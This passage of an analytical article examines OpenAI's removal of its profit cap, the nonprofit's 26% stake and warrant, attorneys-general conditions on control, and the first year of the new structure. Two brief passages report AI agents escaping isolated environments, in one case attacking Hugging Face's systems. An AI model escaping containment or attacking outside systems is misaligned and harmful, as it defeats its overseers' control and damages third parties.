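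In the Advisor Perspectives column, Parmy Olson argued more generally that without the cap, investors' expectations would push OpenAI to release AI systems faster and with too little care for safety, security and fairness. Olson saw nothing wrong with a company maximizing its profits, but found it distasteful for OpenAI to do so "under the guise of being a nonprofit organization".

OpenAI's record under the cap suggests that the cap did little to restrain everyday commercial pressure. Not For Private Gain listed reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet a release date, made its testing less thorough, and failed to give its safety team the computing power it had promised, all while the cap was in force. An investor with a 9x cap still wants OpenAI to grow ninefold as quickly as possible, so the cap does nothing to slow the company down until profits get close to the limit. The cap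 would have mattered most near AGI, when the possible profits were largest, but OpenAI removed it before anyone could see whether it would work then.

A capped company also has little power to slow a race if its rivals have no caps. OpenAI might fall behind while the others continue at the same speed. Altman acknowledged this to Fridman in 2023, saying that OpenAI couldn't control what other companies did. The stop-and-assist commitment has a similar weakness because OpenAI wrote it with one leading project in mind. The typical trigger OpenAI gave was "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If five projects are that close, helping one leaves four others in the race.

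Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a partial answer in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. They wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power" but also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted AI companies to agree on those limits so that cautious ones would not be left behind. Companies could loosen the limits as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

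Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman favored perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the common measure. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. But Altman and Brockman did not say where to set that threshold, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

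They also wrote that in September OpenAI had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models because an AI agent had got out of its isolated training environment. They said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". This counts against Olson's prediction, because OpenAI had ordinary shareholders by then and stopped anyway. But a temporary pause after an alarming incident is much easier to justify to investors than giving up on AGI to help a rival.

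Shared limits on capability would address the race more directly than the profit cap did, because they would also apply to OpenAI's rivals. But they would not restrict how much a company could pay its investors, which the cap did. They also depend on an agreement that did not yet exist when Altman and Brockman wrote, whereas OpenAI could adopt the cap on its own.

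## What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025, and the nonprofit exchanged its old claims on the company's profits for ordinary stock. Those claims included the right to all profits above the cap and a capped stake, which the nonprofit had received in 2019 for assets it transferred to the new for-profit business. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that an independent valuation had set the size of this stake. OpenAI never published that size, but Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites a November 2023 Reuters report that put it at about 2%.

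In return the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the stock. OpenAI valued that stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

That was much more than the nonprofit had seemed likely to get at the start of the year. In January 2025 the stake under discussion was reportedly worth about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company by Not For Private Gain's estimate. In September, Taylor (2025) announced in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the stake would exceed $100 billion. OpenAI's rising valuation explains part of the increase, but the nonprofit's share also grew.

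The nonprofit also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That would take growth of about 16.6% a year until 2040. The further the price is above the tenfold threshold at the end, the more shares the nonprofit gets.

OpenAI describes the warrant as a right to buy shares at a set price. Holders can often pay with some of the shares instead of cash, which would explain why they receive more shares when the share price is higher. For example, a right to buy 100 shares at $10 is worth $500 if the share price is $15, and $500 buys 33 shares. At $20 the right is worth $1,000, or 50 shares, and at $9 it is worth nothing.

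OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers or what caps it had agreed with its investors. Not For Private Gain wrote that it could not fully assess the exchange without this information. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, similarly noted that investors can't calculate how much the warrant might dilute their shares.

The attorneys general had more information about the deal than the public did. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze it. In the agreement he signed with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025), Bonta relied on OpenAI's information that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit, but the agreement doesn't include the figures behind that judgment.

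### When the cap would have paid more

Without those figures, nobody outside OpenAI can compare the old and new claims exactly, but the result depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out relative to the caps. As a simplified illustration, let *V* be the total value that OpenAI ever pays out to its owners, and let *C* be the sum of all the caps. The old claim gave the nonprofit *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* was smaller than *C*. The new claim gives it 0.26*V*. The two are equal when *V* − *C* = 0.26*V*, which means *V* is about 1.35 times *C*. The nonprofit is better off with stock if OpenAI pays out less than that, and would have been better off with the cap if it pays out more.

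The table assumes that the caps add up to $1 trillion, which is a round number and not an estimate.

| Total paid out (*V*) | Old claim (*V* − *C*) | New claim (0.26*V*) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.8 trillion | Nothing | $0.21 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

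Suppose that only the first and last rows can happen, and that the chance of the $20 trillion outcome is *p*. The old claim is worth more on average if 19*p* is greater than 5.2*p* + 0.21(1 − *p*), which is true when *p* is above about 1.5%. On these assumptions, someone who thinks OpenAI has at least a 2% chance of paying out $20 trillion should conclude that the nonprofit gave up more than it got.

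The 1.5% figure assumes that OpenAI's best case is $20 trillion. If the best case is $3 trillion, the chance of reaching it has to be about 15% before the old claim is worth more. Altman's premise about "many great AGI companies" matters most here, because strong competition would make the enormous outcomes less likely.

The real value of *C* is also unknown. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) gives a rough idea of how large one investor's claim could be, but the $92 billion was a target, and Microsoft's cap may have been much higher.

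### Rising caps, dilution and the warrant

The biggest omission is probably the reported 20% annual increase in the caps. If it applied to every investor and nobody received any money in the meantime, caps of $1 trillion would grow to $6.2 trillion after ten years and $15.4 trillion after fifteen. A $20 trillion payout in the fifteenth year would leave the nonprofit $4.6 trillion under the old structure, less than the $5.2 trillion from its stock. The nonprofit's old claim was therefore worth far more if AGI profits came early than if they came late. OpenAI hasn't said which investors the increase covered, so it is hard to tell how much this weakens the case for the cap.

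New investment reduces the nonprofit's claim on OpenAI's profits under either structure. The $122 billion round of March 2026 valued OpenAI at $852 billion including the new money, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. If all the money bought new shares, the nonprofit's stake fell from 26% to about 22% but rose in value to about $190 billion. Under the old structure, the same $122 billion with a 5x cap would have added $610 billion to the amount investors could collect before the nonprofit received any above-cap profits.

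The old 2% stake makes little difference. In the $0.8 trillion case, it would have paid the nonprofit about $16 billion, compared with $208 billion from the new stock.

The warrant could matter a lot more, and it pays in the same very good outcomes as the cap did. But to match the nonprofit's old claim in the $20 trillion case, it would have to raise the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI from 26% to 95%, which would leave almost nothing for the investors the new structure was meant to attract.

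OpenAI can reasonably reply that *V* is not the same under both structures. Taylor argued in September 2025 that the recapitalization would let OpenAI raise the capital its mission required. If the cap deters investors, OpenAI may fall behind and never earn the profits it was supposed to share under the cap.

The same illustration shows roughly how large this effect would have to be. Suppose OpenAI has a 10% chance of the $20 trillion outcome with ordinary stock, and otherwise pays out $0.8 trillion. The nonprofit's stock is then worth $707 billion on average. The old claim would be worth the same if the chance of that outcome under the cap were 3.7%. So ordinary stock is better for the nonprofit if the cap would have reduced the chance by almost two-thirds. That effect is large but not absurd, since investors had made at least $16.6 billion conditional on the change.

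### What control the nonprofit kept

Whether the nonprofit got a good financial deal is a separate question from whether it kept effective control of OpenAI. Jennings and Bonta negotiated over both, and OpenAI had to accept a list of conditions, most of them about control, before they agreed not to object.

The strictest conditions are about safety. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. The Delaware Department of Justice announced these terms in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend all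 its meetings.

Other decisions follow the usual balancing rule for PBCs, whereas under the old structure the mission came first in every decision. Not For Private Gain criticized the new rule for not explicitly covering subjects such as lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission.

The nonprofit appoints all of the PBC's directors, and can remove them, through a special class of shares, Class N. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that these shareholders could use this power against directors who cared too much about the mission. That would be difficult while the nonprofit holds 26% of the stock, because they would need about 90% of all the other shares if every share carries one vote. New share issues will make it easier over time.

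OpenAI also had to keep the Charter. Jennings's condition requires the PBC to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, and Bonta's agreement requires the PBC to publish the Charter. The stop-and-assist commitment therefore remains, but Not For Private Gain pointed out that the commitment is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation and so does not legally bind the company.

The nonprofit lost its separate right to decide what happens to AGI. Under the old structure, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all. Now it can stop a release on safety grounds or replace the PBC's directors.

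Both attorneys general can continue to monitor OpenAI. OpenAI has to give Bonta 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or a material reduction in its own Class N rights. The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission every year, and its senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. Not For Private Gain suggests this might bring more oversight in practice than before, when the attorneys general had broader powers but no regular meetings.

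Overall, it called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It was particularly concerned that almost the same people sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the PBC. Directors who put the PBC first will not use the nonprofit's power to dismiss the PBC's directors, and using it would often mean dismissing themselves.

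Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, went further and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board tried to do so when it fired Altman in 2023, but it quickly reversed the decision, which supports Weissman's doubts.

Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the warrant rewards speed. The nonprofit gets extra shares only if the share price has risen more than tenfold by the deadline, so it has a financial reason to favor quick growth when caution might be better for the public. Its safety committee decides whether a model is safe to release, and delaying a release could cost the nonprofit money.

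The problem is somewhat smaller if the warrant works as OpenAI describes it. Because only the share price at the end of the 15 years counts, the nonprofit gains nothing from a rushed product that lifts the shares for a year or two. But the warrant still has a deadline, which the old right to above-cap profits did not. If OpenAI moved carefully and earned most of its AGI profits after 2040, the warrant would pay only to the extent that investors had already priced those profits in.

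### The first year of the new structure

OpenAI moved toward a stock market listing within months. On 18 May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, which removed one obstacle. On 8 June OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. It had not decided when to list and thought it "may be a while", because some of its plans were easier as a private company, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In late October it was still raising money privately.

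An IPO would let the nonprofit sell shares to pay for grants without giving up control. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explained that the nonprofit's Class N rights are separate from its 26% stake, so it could sell the entire stake and still choose the PBC's board. They presented this as a risk that investors should know about. For the public, it is a limited advantage, because Bonta's agreement lets the nonprofit's own board decide whether to give up the Class N shares, and most of that board's members also sit on the PBC's board.

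In December 2026 The New York Times reported that the nonprofit had become the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. A tax filing obtained by the newspaper valued the nonprofit's interests in OpenAI at about $167 billion on 31 December 2025. Stock accounted for $140.2 billion of this and rights to more shares for the other $26.8 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the article at length. The nonprofit had begun 2025 with about $14 million.

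The $26.8 billion is apparently the value of the warrant, since 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing, describes the total as equity and warrants. If so, it is the first public figure for the warrant's possible value, and it would add about a fifth to the value of the nonprofit's stock. The figure doesn't show how many shares the warrant covers, and the whole $167 billion is an estimate for shares and rights that the nonprofit could not sell on a public market.

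The nonprofit has given away very little of this so far. It promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but set no timetable. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organizations. 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reported that it approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million. The $1 billion is only 0.6% of the nonprofit's assets, but it is a big increase and probably more than the nonprofit would have had under the old structure, which might not have paid it anything for many years.

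American law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on assets of this size. Despite its new name, the OpenAI Foundation is exempt. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity, a category with looser rules.

On 9 September 2026 the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board. This met the attorneys general's requirement that, within a year, a second director join Kolter in serving only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain had asked for a new, independent director with relevant expertise, and Christiano fits that description well. But in July OpenAI had added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards, so nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still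 had duties to the PBC too.

Around the first anniversary of the restructuring, its critics published an *OpenAI Report Card*. They concluded that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements" on nonprofit control but "not the intent". They also listed business deals in which OpenAI's leaders had a personal interest, including a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. These interests matter because the attorneys general's conditions require a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, and the PBC's board itself decides who counts as independent.

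The critics were harsher about safety. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. The safety committee could not have prevented this by blocking a release, because the agents escaped before OpenAI had released them. The committee can also review how OpenAI develops its models, and the incident suggests that it had not used this power well enough.

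The critics also accused OpenAI of dismantling four safety teams. This is weaker evidence against the new structure, since OpenAI dissolved two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, while the profit cap was still in force.

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Maroussia Lévesque (2026) asked more generally whether a company's legal structure affects what it does. She compared OpenAI with Google, an ordinary for-profit corporation, and Anthropic, whose structure includes a trust meant to protect its mission, and concluded that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" when money and mission conflict. If she is right, the nonprofit's remaining powers may not change OpenAI's behavior much, and the old structure may not have either. But even if OpenAI had pursued profit as hard as any of its rivals, the investors' contracts would still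 have given the nonprofit everything above the profit caps.
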